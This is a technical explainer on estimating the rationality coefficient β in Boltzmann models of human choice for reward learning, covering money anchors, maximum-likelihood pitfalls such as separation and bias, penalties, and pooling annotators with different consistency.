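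People can also state the strength of their preferences in money. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) had five people state how much they would pay to replace one chatbot reply with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. They object that how often people choose an option may not show how much the choice matters. Nearly everyone prefers a reply without an obvious spelling mistake, and the same is true of dangerous medical advice, so the Boltzmann model assigns both improvements about the same reward. If reward is measured in dollars instead, people choose about as consistently on spelling as on medicine with far less money at stake, so no single β per dollar would describe both.

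Whitfill and Slocum's model, trained on the stated amounts, predicted held-out amounts with 56% lower squared error than a model trained on choices alone. Some of the gap could come from scale, since rewards learned from choices have no natural unit and squared error penalises predictions on the wrong scale. The amounts were also hypothetical. To make people comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. This removes the dollar as a common unit, so someone who cares twice as much as another person about every reply gets the same scores.

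### Estimating β from payments

*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux et al., 2026) describes how to estimate β by varying payments. In its main application, a grid operator pays households to shift their electricity use, such as heating. The operator wants the plan with the lowest total discomfort, so it has to express each household's discomfort in money and add up the amounts. The main analysis assumes that β is 1. If a household's β were actually 0.5, the operator would learn βθ instead of θ, the household's discomfort would appear half as large as it is, and the plan would demand too much of that household.

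An appendix drops this assumption. The household's utility from a plan a is the payment p(a) minus the cost θ·φ(a), where φ(a) lists the plan's features. Its probability of choosing a over another plan a′ is

P(a over a′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[Δp − θ·(φ(a) − φ(a′))])),

where Δp = p(a) − p(a′) is the difference in payment. The payment has a known weight of 1, and this makes it an anchor.

The operator first asks questions in which both plans pay the same. Since Δp is zero, maximum-likelihood estimation can recover only the product βθ, giving an estimate θ̃. The operator then asks questions in which the payments differ. Any two plans would do in principle, because βθ has already been estimated. Landolt and colleagues analyse the simplest case, in which the household sees the same plan twice with different payments. The costs cancel, and the household picks the better-paid version with probability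 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔp)). The operator uses these answers to compute an estimate β̂, then calculates the weights as θ̂ = θ̃/β̂.

Suppose the features in the running example are two kinds of discomfort, with u = (1.52, 1.99), and the better option is the one with less discomfort. The person also answers 200 questions in which one version of a plan pays a dollar more, and picks that version 150 times. The odds are 3 to 1, so β̂ is ln 3, or 1.10 per dollar. Dividing u by 1.10 gives values of $1.38 and $1.81 per unit for the two kinds of discomfort.

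The error in the weights has two parts:

θ̂ − θ = (θ̃ − βθ)/β̂ + βθ(1/β̂ − 1/β).

One comes from the error in the scaled weights. The other comes from the error in β̂, and it stretches or shrinks all the weights by the same factor. Landolt and colleagues bound both. Let γ₁ and γ₂ be limits that the errors in θ̃ and β̂ exceed only with small probability, with the error in θ̃ measured relative to the questions asked. Let d be the number of features, B the largest possible length of θ, and L the largest possible length of φ(a). If the operator chooses informative pairs of plans and asks K questions at each stage, then with high probability the estimated cost difference between any two plans is wrong by at most

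(2γ₁/β) · √(d / (K − d(d+1)/2)) + 4BLγ₂/β.

Apart from logarithmic factors, both terms shrink in proportion to 1/√K, so halving the error takes about four times as many questions. They also grow as β falls. The proof assumes that γ₂ is at most β/2, which keeps β̂ above half the true value, so the operator never divides by a number close to zero. Landolt and colleagues conclude that their mechanism keeps its guarantees when β is unknown, as long as people are "somewhat rational". Their simulations generate every answer with β = 1, so they do not test the procedure for unknown β.

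The condition on γ₂ matters in practice. In the example, β̂ has a standard error of 0.16 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 to 1.42. Even if 1.52 were exact, the cost of the first kind of discomfort could be between $1.07 and $1.95. If the true β were 0.1 per dollar, 200 one-dollar questions would give a standard error of 0.14, and the answers could not rule out a β of zero, at which the costs become infinite. Carson and Czajkowski (2019) find the same problem with the standard practice of dividing by a price coefficient. The correct standard error of the ratio is undefined because, whatever the estimate, the true price coefficient might be arbitrarily close to zero. An analyst can avoid the division by estimating the monetary values directly, but that adds no information about β.

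Larger payment differences add information about β. Raising the differences from one dollar to ten reduces the standard error at β = 0.1 from 0.14 to 0.016. The benefit disappears once the differences are so large that it is almost certain which version people will pick. For a given number of questions, β̂ is most precise when people pick the better-paid version about 92% of the time.

If the operator offers a household the same plan with a payment of either five dollars or six, the household will almost always take the six. In the random-error derivation, people err because they misjudge what an option is worth, and they would presumably misjudge two copies of one plan in the same way, so the errors would cancel. The operator would then estimate a β far higher than the one that describes choices between different plans, and dividing by it would make every cost look too small. Questions that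 vary the plan and the payment together avoid this, because the household has to weigh discomfort against money. The operator can fit all the answers at once by treating the payment difference as one more feature, whose coefficient is β.

### When value is not linear in money

All of this assumes that value is linear in money, so that the tenth dollar is worth as much as the first. Landolt and colleagues build this in by defining utility as payment minus cost, and Whitfill and Slocum state it as an assumption. If each extra dollar is worth less than the last, fitting a linear model can make that curvature look like noise.

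Suppose that a payment's value to a person is the square root of the number of dollars, and that the person chooses with β = 2 on that scale. One dollar is worth 1 more than nothing, and 16 dollars are worth 4 − 3 = 1 more than 9 dollars, so the person takes the larger amount 88% of the time in both choices. A learner that assumes value is linear in money infers a β of 2 per dollar from the first choice and 2/7, or about 0.29, from the second. The person then appears one-seventh as rational when the sums are larger, although their consistency relative to what the money is worth to them has not changed.

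One reply is to keep the payments within a narrow range, since any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. But small differences in payment make the estimate of β imprecise.

Another reply is to estimate the curve. The researcher offers the same difference in dollars on top of several base amounts and checks whether choices become less consistent as the base grows. Noise of a fixed size would affect choices equally at every base amount, while curvature would produce a trend. The method works only if β stays constant across the amounts. If people take less care over a dollar when it is added to fifty, the trend could reflect either the value of money or the care they take, and the researcher cannot tell which from choices alone.

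Choice modellers also let the price coefficient depend on income. For example, *problem set 2 solutions*, from a course on these models, first uses a single price coefficient for students' commuting choices and values an hour of driving at $9.60 and an hour on the bus at $3.83. It then lets the cost coefficient vary inversely with income, so that a student with twice the income has half the β per dollar. This is what one would expect if the value of money were logarithmic. Varying the coefficient this way corrects for differences between richer and poorer people, but each dollar in the questions still counts the same for any one person.

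Experimenters can also pay in lottery tickets, each of which adds the same amount to the chance of winning a fixed prize. Under expected utility theory, ten extra percentage points are worth the same whatever the starting chance, so the curvature of utility for money no longer matters, and β measures choice consistency per percentage point of winning chance. People often depart from that theory, for instance by overweighting small chances, and the value of an extra ticket then depends on the starting chance.

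## How is the joint maximum-likelihood estimate computed, and when does it fail?

Once an anchor fixes the size of the reward, β and the reward weights have a joint maximum-likelihood estimate. For single choices, ordinary logistic regression computes it. The estimate of β can still be infinite or much too high, especially when there are few answers or the person is very consistent.

### When the reward is known

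The simplest case has only one unknown. In the calibration task that Ghosal and colleagues use, for instance, the experimenter chooses the reward and only β is left to estimate. If cᵢ is the option a person picks in question i, the log-likelihood is

L(β) = Σᵢ [βR(cᵢ) − log Σ exp(βR(c))],

where the inner sum runs over the options c in that question. Its slope is

dL/dβ = Σᵢ [R(cᵢ) − Eᵢ(R)],

where Eᵢ(R) is the average reward that the model predicts for question i at that β. The slope is zero when the total reward of the person's choices equals the total that the model expects. The maximum-likelihood estimate is therefore the β at which the model does exactly as well as the person did.

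In the two-feature example, if the worse option in each question is worth 0, the 82 better answers to the first kind of question earn 0.6 each and the 88 better answers to the second kind earn 0.8 each, for a total of 119.6. The expected total under the model is 93.9 at β = 1, 119.5 at β = 2.5 and 135.7 at β = 5, so the estimate is just above 2.5. Answering at random would earn 70 on average, and always choosing the better option would earn 140. A total between 70 and 140 gives a finite, positive estimate. A total of 140 gives an infinite estimate, and a total below 70 gives a negative one, which becomes zero if the learner allows only β ≥ 0.

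The second derivative of L is minus the sum of the variances of the reward in each question, with the options weighted by the model's choice probabilities. It is never positive, so the log-likelihood has no second peak to mislead a search. The standard error of β is approximately

1 / √(sum of the variances).

For two options whose rewards differ by Δ, the variance is p(1 − p)Δ², where p is the probability of picking the better one. A question with equally good options adds no information. A very easy question adds little, because p is almost 1. At β = 2.5, a gap of 4 contributes about 90 times less than a gap of 0.8. The 200 questions in the example contribute 12.1 in total, so the standard error for known weights is 1/√12.1 ≈ 0.29.

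### When the reward is unknown

Now suppose the learner knows only that the weights have a Euclidean length of one. It can ignore that constraint at first and fit the scaled weights u = βθ by logistic regression. It then sets β to the length of the fitted vector û and θ to its direction:

β̂ = |û| and θ̂ = û/|û|.

This is the joint maximum because each pair of a positive β and a unit-length θ corresponds to exactly one nonzero u, and vice versa. A pair and its u give the answers the same probability, so the best u gives the best pair. In the example, û is (1.52, 1.99), which gives β̂ = 2.50 and θ̂ = (0.61, 0.80).

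Kuchelmeister and van de Geer (2023), in *Finite sample rates for logistic regression with small noise or few samples*, also split the logistic estimate into its direction and length. They use the direction to predict which answer is more likely and the length to estimate the signal-to-noise ratio.

Fitting u first also prevents gradient ascent from stopping at a merely local maximum, because the log-likelihood is concave in u. A search over β and θ separately can get stuck if θ points the wrong way. The likelihood then rises as β falls, and the search may drive β to zero, where θ no longer affects the likelihood and the gradient can't correct it.

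### How precise the estimate is

The unit-length constraint removes the flat direction in the likelihood, so β now has a standard error. In the example, each kind of question involves one feature, and the errors in the two scaled weights are independent. With 100 answers to each kind, their variances are about 0.067 and 0.095. A small error in û changes its length only by the part that lies along θ, so

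standard error of β̂ ≈ √(0.6² × 0.067 + 0.8² × 0.095) = 0.29.

The 95% interval runs from about 1.9 to 3.1. The standard error is 0.292, compared with 0.288 when the weights are known. Having to learn the direction barely increases the standard error here, because the two kinds of question are about equally informative. The direction has a standard error of about 6 degrees.

A more consistent person makes the direction easier to learn and β harder. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, prove this for normally distributed features. With d features, n answers and a β above about 2.7, the errors are, with high probability, at most a constant times

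√((d + t)/(βn)) for the direction and √(β³(d + t)/n) for the length,

where a larger t makes the guarantee more certain. If β quadruples, the bound for the direction halves and the bound for β becomes eight times as large. Once the gap between two options is large compared with 1/β, the person almost always picks the better one, and the answer would have been the same at twice the β. Only near ties help to measure β, and a high β makes near ties rare.

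*On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression* (Hsu and Mazumdar, 2023) derives how many answers any method needs to estimate the direction alone. Apart from logarithmic factors, reaching an error of ε takes about d/(β²ε²) answers when β is below 1 and d/(βε²) when β is between 1 and 1/ε. Above 1/ε it takes about d/ε, and greater consistency no longer reduces the number. For an error of 0.1, a person with β = 10 needs to answer about a tenth as many questions as a person with β = 1.

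The choice of questions matters as much as their number. The example has no near ties, because the reward gaps between options are always 0.6 or 0.8. With 100 answers of each kind, the standard error formula gives 0.67 at β = 5 and 4.5 at β = 10. If the options differed by a quarter of a unit instead of a whole unit, the standard error at β = 10 would drop to about 1.2. To measure a high β, a learner therefore has to choose pairs with similar rewards under its current estimate.

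### Tasks with several steps

Logistic regression isn't enough for demonstrations in a sequential task, because an action's value depends on the weights through everything that may happen after it. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) describes the usual approach, gradient ascent on the likelihood of the observed actions under a Boltzmann model. With β included, one round goes as follows.

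1. Compute the reward of every situation and action from the current θ.
2. Solve the Bellman equation for the action values Q, usually by value iteration, which applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing.
3. Turn the values into choice probabilities with exp(βQ), and add up the logarithms of the probabilities of the actions the demonstrator took.
4. Move β and θ a small step in the direction that raises this sum, rescale θ to length one, and start again.

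When the model uses optimal action values, the slope of the log-likelihood in β has the same form as for a known reward. It is the sum, over the observed steps, of the chosen action's value minus the average action value under the model's action probabilities. The slope in θ is β times the same sum, with each action's value replaced by the feature totals that follow from that action.

With soft values, β is updated by comparing total reward over whole demonstrations. Beliaev and Pedarsani showed that the slope of the log-likelihood in β amounts to the demonstrator's total reward minus the model's, so β decreases if the model earns more reward than the demonstrator.

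*Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024) computes action values by replacing the maximum in value iteration with an average over actions, weighted by their Boltzmann probabilities. This average changes smoothly with the reward weights, whereas optimal values have kinks where the best action switches. However, value iteration with this average may not converge to a single answer.

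In all three versions, the choice probabilities depend only on βθ, provided the entropy bonus in the soft values has weight 1/β. The learner can therefore set β to 1, fit u, and then split it into length and direction, as with comparisons.

Most of the computation is in the second step. In a task with 1,000 situations and 4 actions, where any action may lead to any situation, one pass of value iteration takes about 4 million multiplications. With a discount factor of 0.95, reducing the initial error by a factor of a million takes about 270 passes, or roughly a billion multiplications for one candidate reward. A search may try hundreds of candidates. Starting each solution from the previous one saves much of this work, and each pass takes less computation in the many tasks where an action can lead to only a few situations. Value iteration also requires the probability that each action leads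 to each situation. When the learner does not know these probabilities, Beliaev and Pedarsani suggest using Q-learning to learn the soft values from experience and estimating the feature totals from simulated runs.

The search can also end at the wrong peak of the likelihood. Suppose a walker can stay on a road, which is worth nothing, or enter a park and take either a sunny path, worth u, or a shady one, worth −u. The park is worth |u| to someone who will take the better path. If the learner sees only that the walker enters the park 75% of the time, then u = 1.10 and u = −1.10 fit this equally well, and the values in between fit it worse. A few observations of the walker on the sunny path would make the positive peak higher, but a search that started at a negative u could still stop at the negative peak, which has nearly the same β but rewards of the opposite sign.

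*Learning Reward Models for Cooperative Trajectory Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) claims only that gradient ascent finds locally optimal parameters. Running the search from several starting points reduces the risk of stopping at a poor local optimum. This risk is absent when actions have deterministic outcomes, later rewards are not discounted and the demonstrator follows the soft model, because the log-likelihood of complete demonstrations is then concave in u.

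### Infinite estimates

Statisticians call the data completely separated when some set of weights agrees with every answer the person gave. Scaling up those weights makes every answer more probable, so the likelihood keeps rising towards its upper limit without reaching it at any finite u, and the estimate of β is infinite.

Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, explain that the estimate is also infinite under quasi-complete separation, where some nonzero weights never contradict an answer but give the two options equal reward in some of the questions. In the example, the weights (1, 0) give both options equal reward in every question about feature 2. If the answers about feature 1 are unanimous, these weights contradict no answer, so β̂ is infinite whatever the person said about feature 2.

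With five answers to each kind of question and a true β of 2.5, all five answers agree with probability 0.365 for the first kind and 0.530 for the second. The chance of unanimous answers to at least one kind is 1 − 0.635 × 0.470, or about 70%. The table gives the chance of an infinite estimate for other cases.

| Answers to each kind of question | True β = 1 | True β = 2.5 | True β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
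| 5 | 26% | 70% | 98% |
| 10 | 4% | 38% | 94% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 10% | 81% |
| 50 | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 46% |

In the remaining 30% of data sets with five answers and a true β of 2.5, the estimate is finite but too low. The answers in these data sets split four to one at most, which gives a scaled weight of 1.39, so β̂ can't exceed 1.96.

The estimated direction can also be wrong. Suppose the person picks the better option in all five questions of the first kind and in four of five questions of the second. The second scaled weight is 1.39 while the first grows without limit, so θ̂ approaches (1, 0). This estimate implies that feature 2 hardly matters, although it matters more than feature 1. If the person picks the better option every time in both kinds, any two positive weights fit perfectly, so the likelihood doesn't determine the direction.

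Adding features makes an infinite estimate more likely, because a richer set of rewards can fit more sets of answers. Candès and Sur find that when the features are normally distributed and unrelated to the answers, large problems are almost certain to be separated if there are fewer than two answers per feature. A reward model with 4,096 features would therefore need more than 8,192 comparisons, even from someone answering at random. A consistent person has to answer more comparisons. Chardon and colleagues prove that the number required is, up to a constant, β times the number of features.

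They also show that separation can occur even when the person makes mistakes. When the number of answers is well above both β and the number of features but well below their product, the true weights usually contradict some of the answers, while some other weights agree with all of them. The learner then finds a wrong reward under which the person made no mistakes.

The same thing happens with demonstrations if every observed action is the single best one under some candidate reward, because scaling that reward up keeps making the demonstrations more probable. A skilled driver who demonstrates one short route often produces such data.

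Software may report a finite estimate when the true one is infinite. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) fits the Bradley–Terry model to 262 basketball games, including 17 played by the Philadelphia 76ers, who lost them all. The maximum-likelihood estimate of that team's strength is minus infinity, but a standard routine in R returned −19.24, with a standard error of 845 and no warning. Such a number depends on when the program stops, and *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* warns that different packages can give very different answers for the same separated data.

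A linear program can detect separation before the fit. It maximises the total margin by which the reward weights favour the chosen options, with each weight kept between −1 and 1 and no rejected option allowed to score higher than the chosen one. If the maximum is above zero, the estimate is infinite.

When the estimate of β is infinite, the data still set a lower limit on β but no upper limit. If the weights in the example were known and the person gave the better answer ten times out of ten, any β below about 1.5 would make that record less than 5% likely.

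### Bias in small samples

Even when the estimate of β is finite, it tends to be too high once the samples are large enough to make separation rare. One reason is that chance errors of equal size in the number of better choices do not cancel in the log-odds. If a person picks the better option 88 times out of 100, the scaled weight is 1.99. It would be 0.45 higher if they had picked that option 92 times, but only 0.33 lower if they had picked it 84 times.

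Taking the length of û adds to the bias. An error perpendicular to the true direction makes the vector longer whichever way it points, and each additional feature adds another such error. In the example with 100 answers of each kind, the skewed log-odds add about 0.04 to β̂ on average, and the perpendicular errors add about 0.015. Their sum is a fifth of the standard error, which is harmless for one person. The bias matters more when a researcher averages estimates from many people who each answered a few questions, because it does not average out.

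Nemes, Jonasson and colleagues (2009) measured the effect in *Bias in odds ratios by logistic regression modelling and sample size* by drawing 1,000 samples at each of many sizes from a simulated population. For a coefficient with a true value of 2, the average overestimate was about 24/n, or 0.24 with 100 observations and 0.024 with 1,000. A negative coefficient was estimated as too negative. Kosmidis and Firth note that the bias in logistic regression points roughly along the vector of true coefficients. The bias therefore lengthens u more than it changes its direction, so if the reward vector is fixed to unit length, most of the bias ends up in β.

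The bias persists in large samples when there are many features. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 observations with 800 features and found that the fitted coefficients clustered around 1.5 times their true values. The length of such a vector is at least 50% too high, so a learner would report a β of 3 or more for a person whose β is 2. In a similar simulation, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 4.75, compared with the 2.66 predicted by the usual formula.

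These results assume independent, normally distributed features and an exact maximum-likelihood fit. Chatbot developers usually train the whole reward model in small steps, as Liu, Shi and Sun describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and often stop before the likelihood reaches its peak, so the factor of 1.5 may not apply to their models. But even matching the simulation's five comparisons per feature would take about 20,000 comparisons for a model with 4,096 features.

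### Why a penalty on the weights is not an anchor

A common cure for overfitting is to subtract a penalty for large weights and maximise L − λ|θ|², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This works if β is fixed. If β is free, the learner can avoid the penalty by shrinking θ and raising β to compensate. For any scaled weights u, the weights are θ = u/β and the penalty is

λ|u|²/β²,

which goes to zero as β grows. With λ = 1 and the fitted û from the example, the penalty is 6.3 at β = 1, 0.063 at β = 10 and 0.0006 at β = 100, while the fit to the answers stays the same. The penalised likelihood has no maximum. A search drifts towards zero weights and an infinite β, and the values it reports depend on when it stops. The penalty doesn't reduce overfitting either, because u approaches its unpenalised estimate. Penalising the sum of the absolute weights fails for the same reason.

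Penalising β as well gives definite values. If the learner subtracts λ|θ|² + μβ², then for a given u the split with the smallest penalty has β² = |u|√(λ/μ). With equal and very weak penalties, the example gives β ≈ 1.58 and weights of the same length. Making λ sixteen times as large as μ doubles β and halves the weights. The ratio of β to |θ| depends only on the ratio of the two penalties, and the answers don't affect it.

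### Remedies

The remedy that keeps the anchor intact is to penalise u and split it into β and θ only afterwards. Maximising L − λ|u|² always gives a finite estimate, because the penalty grows without limit while L can't rise above zero. But when the data are separated, the estimate depends largely on λ. For a person who chose the better answer five times out of five in each kind of question, β̂ is 5.8 with λ = 0.01, 3.2 with λ = 0.1 and 1.1 with λ = 1.

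Firth's correction is a penalty with no strength to choose. It adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix to L, which is equivalent to using the Jeffreys prior, a standard default. Kosmidis and Firth prove that the estimate is always finite in logistic regression, provided the questions vary enough to involve every weight. The correction also removes the largest part of the small-sample bias in the coefficients. In the example, it amounts to adding half an answer to each side of the count, so 82 against 18 becomes 82.5 against 18.5. With 100 answers of each kind, β̂ moves from 2.50 to 2.46. With five unanimous answers of each kind, β̂ is 3.39.

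That last number is also the highest estimate that ten answers of this kind can produce, however consistent the person is. The usual 95% interval around it ends at about 6.6, so it would never contain a true β of 10. Kosmidis and Firth point out that with any data set of fixed size, the usual intervals never contain the true coefficient if it is large enough.

A learner can also set an upper bound on β. Kuchelmeister and van de Geer prefer this to a penalty because the bound changes nothing when the ordinary estimate lies below it, whereas a penalty always pulls the estimate towards zero. On separated data, the estimate equals the bound and should be read as a minimum for β. Kuchelmeister and van de Geer also prove that, for normally distributed features, the estimated direction remains accurate when the noise is too small to measure, with an error roughly proportional to the number of features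 divided by the number of answers. A learner that only needs to rank options can then do without β. The guarantee depends on varied questions, and in the example with only two kinds of question, the direction can be wrong.

Another option is to collect more answers until the separation disappears. *Bring More Data!* compared this strategy with Firth's correction on the original data and found that collecting more performed adequately but used observations relatively inefficiently. Questions with smaller gaps between the options would help more than easy ones, which a consistent person will keep answering the same way.

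Bayesian learners can use a proper prior, one whose probabilities add up to one. A flat prior on β with no upper limit is not proper, and it fails on completely separated data because the likelihood levels off above zero as β grows. The product of the likelihood and the prior then has infinite area, so it cannot be normalized into a posterior. A proper prior avoids this, but with separated data it almost entirely determines the upper end of the posterior.

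## What can be learned from several tasks, demonstrators or kinds of feedback?

A learner often has several sets of choices, such as one person's behaviour in several tasks, several people's answers to the same questions, or one person's demonstrations and comparisons. The learner can recover only the scaled weights, u = βθ, from each set alone. If the sets share β or the reward, it can learn more about both, but it usually still needs a way to fix the overall scale.

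### Counting the unknowns

Suppose a learner has K sets of choices and each reward has d weights. With unlimited and varied data, it can work out the d scaled weights for each set. The table shows what it still cannot determine.

| What the sets have in common | Unknowns | Numbers the choices determine | Left undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | K(d + 1) | Kd | K scales |
| β | Kd + 1 | Kd | one scale |
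| β, and one task's reward is known | (K − 1)d + 1 | (K − 1)d + 1 | nothing |
| The reward | K + d | K + d − 1 | one scale |
| β and the reward | d + 1 | d | one scale |

If a person has the same β in every task but a separate reward in each, the choices determine the rewards' relative sizes but not β. Suppose the scaled weights have a length of 2 in a kitchen task and 6 in a driving task. The driving reward is then three times as large as the kitchen reward, but β could be 1, with rewards of length 2 and 6, or 2, with rewards of length 1 and 3. A third task wouldn't determine β, because it would add d new unknowns along with its d scaled weights.

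If a person has the same β in every task, one task with a known reward is enough to determine β and the size of the other rewards. For example, the demonstrations might show that β times the length of the reward vector is 2 in a kitchen task and 6 in a driving task. If an experimenter tells the person to pursue a kitchen reward of length 1, β must be 2, and the driving reward has length 3. But if the person is only half as consistent when driving, β is 1 in that task and the driving reward has length 6. The learner can't detect this error from the driving data, because for any β it assumes, some size of reward fits them. A hierarchical prior weakens the assumption by treating the coefficients of different tasks as similar instead of equal.

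### Two people who want the same thing

Ana, the person in the running example, gave answers that yield scaled weights of (1.52, 1.99). Ben answers the same 200 questions and picks the better option in 65 of the 100 questions of the first kind and 69 of the 100 of the second, so his scaled weights are (0.62, 0.80). For both people, the second weight is about 1.3 times the first, so a single reward fits them both, with a larger β for Ana. The scale of that reward is still a matter of convention.

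| Anchor | Ana's β | Ben's β | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's β is 1 | 2.47 | 1 | (0.61, 0.80) |
| Ana's β is 1 | 1 | 0.40 | (1.52, 1.99) |
| The weights have length 1 | 2.50 | 1.01 | (0.61, 0.79) |

All three rows predict the same answers, and in all three Ana's coefficient is about 2.5 times Ben's. The answers determine this ratio but not the two coefficients themselves. With 200 answers from each person, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.5 to 4.0. Adding Ben's answers to Ana's reduces the standard error of the direction of the shared weights only slightly, from 6.4 degrees to 5.6, because Ana's answers carry between three and four times as much information about it.

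The learner can check part of the assumption that Ana and Ben share a reward by fitting them separately, with 2d parameters, and then together, with d + 1. If they share a reward, twice the drop in log-likelihood approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with d − 1 degrees of freedom. In the example the drop is practically zero. A large drop would show that the two want different things, but the test can't detect whether one cares more strongly than the other, since caring more looks the same as having a larger β.

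Two kinds of feedback from one person can take the place of Ana and Ben. Ghosal and colleagues allow demonstrations and comparisons to have different coefficients. The ratio of the coefficients is identifiable only if some feature matters in both kinds of feedback. If the demonstrations differ only in feature 1 and the comparisons only in feature 2, the learner finds the demonstration coefficient times θ₁ and the comparison coefficient times θ₂. Any ratio of the coefficients fits these two products, and each ratio implies a different trade-off between the features.

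### The precedent in choice modelling

Economists and marketing researchers met this problem when they combined data from different sources. Swait and Louviere (1993) warned in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models* that the unit of utility in a fitted logit model is inversely related to the variance of the errors. Two groups with identical tastes can therefore have fitted coefficients of different sizes. Choice modellers now commonly pool two data sets by setting the scale of one to 1 and estimating the relative scale of the other, as in the first row of Ana and Ben's table.

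Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, also allowed tastes to differ. In their model, a person's weights are the average weights multiplied by a personal scale, plus other personal differences. They fitted it to ten surveys about choices such as medical tests, mobile phones and pizza deliveries. In all ten, a model with personal scales scored better on two statistical criteria that reward a good fit and penalise extra parameters. On a third criterion, the model without them scored slightly better in two surveys about charge cards. Personal scales accounted for more of the improvement in fit when people chose medical procedures or phones than when they chose pizza or holidays. Fiebig and colleagues tentatively suggest that people differ more in consistency when the options are complicated.

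Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, answer that such results cannot distinguish consistency from taste, because correlated tastes can produce the same pattern as personal scales. They argue that the generalized model fits better because it allows a wider range of shapes for the distribution of weights. Their objection applies when both scale and taste vary at random from person to person, but not when a model ties the scale to measured facts about people or their circumstances. Even then, they warn, the scale can pick up differences in taste that the model leaves out.

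### Predicting β from facts about the annotator

Liu, Lu and Sun use measured facts in this way in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. All annotators share one reward, and an annotator's coefficient depends on x, a list of characteristics such as age and familiarity with chatbots:

σ(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ₁ψ₁(x) + γ₂ψ₂(x) + …

Here σ(x) replaces β, the ψs are known functions of the characteristics, and the learner estimates the γs together with the reward weights θ. σ(x) can also be negative, which describes an annotator who tends to prefer the worse reply.

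The term ψ₀ fixes the scale of θ because it has no γ to estimate. The choices let us estimate σ(x)θ, which equals ψ₀(x)θ + γ₁ψ₁(x)θ + …, so the part that varies with ψ₀ gives θ without an unknown multiplier. Without ψ₀, doubling every γ and halving θ would leave all the choice probabilities unchanged. For example, let ψ₀ be 1 for everyone, and let ψ₁ be 1 for experienced annotators and 0 for novices. Novices then have a rationality coefficient of 1 by definition, and experienced annotators have 1 + γ₁. If Ben is a novice and Ana is experienced, the best fit has γ₁ = 1.47, as in the first row of their table. Unless a researcher has independent knowledge of ψ₀, choosing it amounts to the usual convention of setting one coefficient by hand.

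Liu, Lu and Sun require that ψ₀ is not zero everywhere. This isn't quite enough to fix the scale, which is also free when ψ₀ is a weighted sum of the other ψs and the γs can cancel it. They exclude that case by later assuming that the information matrix has an inverse.

#### Fitting the model

For a fixed γ, estimating θ is a logistic regression, and so is estimating γ for a fixed θ. The negative log-likelihood is therefore convex, or bowl-shaped, in each separately, but it is not convex in both together. Suppose an annotator's choices are most probable when the coefficient times a weight is 4. A coefficient of 1 with a weight of 4 then fits as well as a coefficient of 4 with a weight of 1. Halfway between them, both numbers are 2.5 and their product is 6.25, which fits worse. The negative log-likelihood is therefore higher at the midpoint than at both ends, which is impossible for a convex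 function.

The learner could avoid the product by fitting a separate coefficient for each pairing of an annotator feature with a reply feature, which would make the problem a single logistic regression. But in the paper's application to language models, this would require about 78,000 coefficients, more than the number of comparisons.

Liu, Lu and Sun use alternating gradient descent instead. Each round moves θ a small step downhill while γ stays fixed, and then moves γ a small step downhill using the new θ. They prove that after T rounds on n comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/n,

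|θ_T − θ\*|² + |γ_T − γ\*|² ≤ ρᵀb² + c·log(1/δ) / ((1 − ρ)n),

where the stars mark the true values, b limits the distance of the starting point from them, c is a constant and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The first term on the right is what remains of the starting error, and it shrinks by the same factor in every round. The second is sampling error, which more rounds cannot reduce.

The proof requires features and parameters of limited size, enough variety among both annotators and replies, small steps and a large enough sample. The search must start close to the true values, and the interaction between θ and γ must be weak, so that an error in one can barely compensate for an error in the other. The last two conditions are hard to check in practice because they depend on the true values. The paper's printed update rules leave out ψ₀, so a program that followed them literally would have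 no anchor. The omission is probably a mistake, since the simulations recover parameters of the right size.

#### Confidence intervals

In large samples, the estimates have the same normal distribution as the maximum-likelihood estimate, which gives confidence intervals for both the reward and the γs. Estimating γ widens the intervals for the reward. Suppose Ben's coefficient is the anchor. If we knew that Ana's was 2.47 times as large, the standard error of the length of θ would be about 0.10. If we have to estimate the ratio, Ana's answers no longer help determine the length, and the standard error is 0.21.

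Liu, Lu and Sun tested the intervals on 2,000 simulated data sets of each size, with three reward weights and two γs. The 95% intervals contained the true parameters 95.8% of the time with 200 comparisons and 95.2% with 600. Intervals for the rewards of particular replies contained the true values 92% to 94% of the time with 200 comparisons and about 95% with 600. The parameter intervals were very wide, with an average length of 2.55 with 200 comparisons and 1.26 with 600, while the true values lay between 0.25 and 0.5. The test conditions were also favourable, since the simulated annotators followed the model exactly and the learner was given the true ψ₀.

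#### Results with language models

Their real data came from PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated replies from language models. They converted the ratings into 42,306 comparisons and described each reply by 2,048 features from a small language model. They used the first listed annotator characteristic as ψ₀ but give no reason to think that it raises the coefficient by exactly 1, so the fitted γs are multiples of its unknown effect. If that effect were negative, the best fit would reverse the sign of the reward, and if it were close to zero, the γs would become very large.

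The fitted coefficient was 0.28 higher for annotators aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline group, and 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models. It was 0.08 lower for people unsure whether they had used one directly, and only 0.009 higher for people fluent in English. All of these differences were statistically significant, but the intervals look too narrow. For example, the interval for men runs from 0.050 to 0.057. Even if men had made all 42,306 comparisons, an interval that narrow would require the rewards of the two replies being compared to differ typically by more than 4. The paper lists rewards for two pairs of replies, which differ by 0.02 and 1.55. The formula for the intervals also treats all comparisons as independent, although each annotator made about 28 of them on average.

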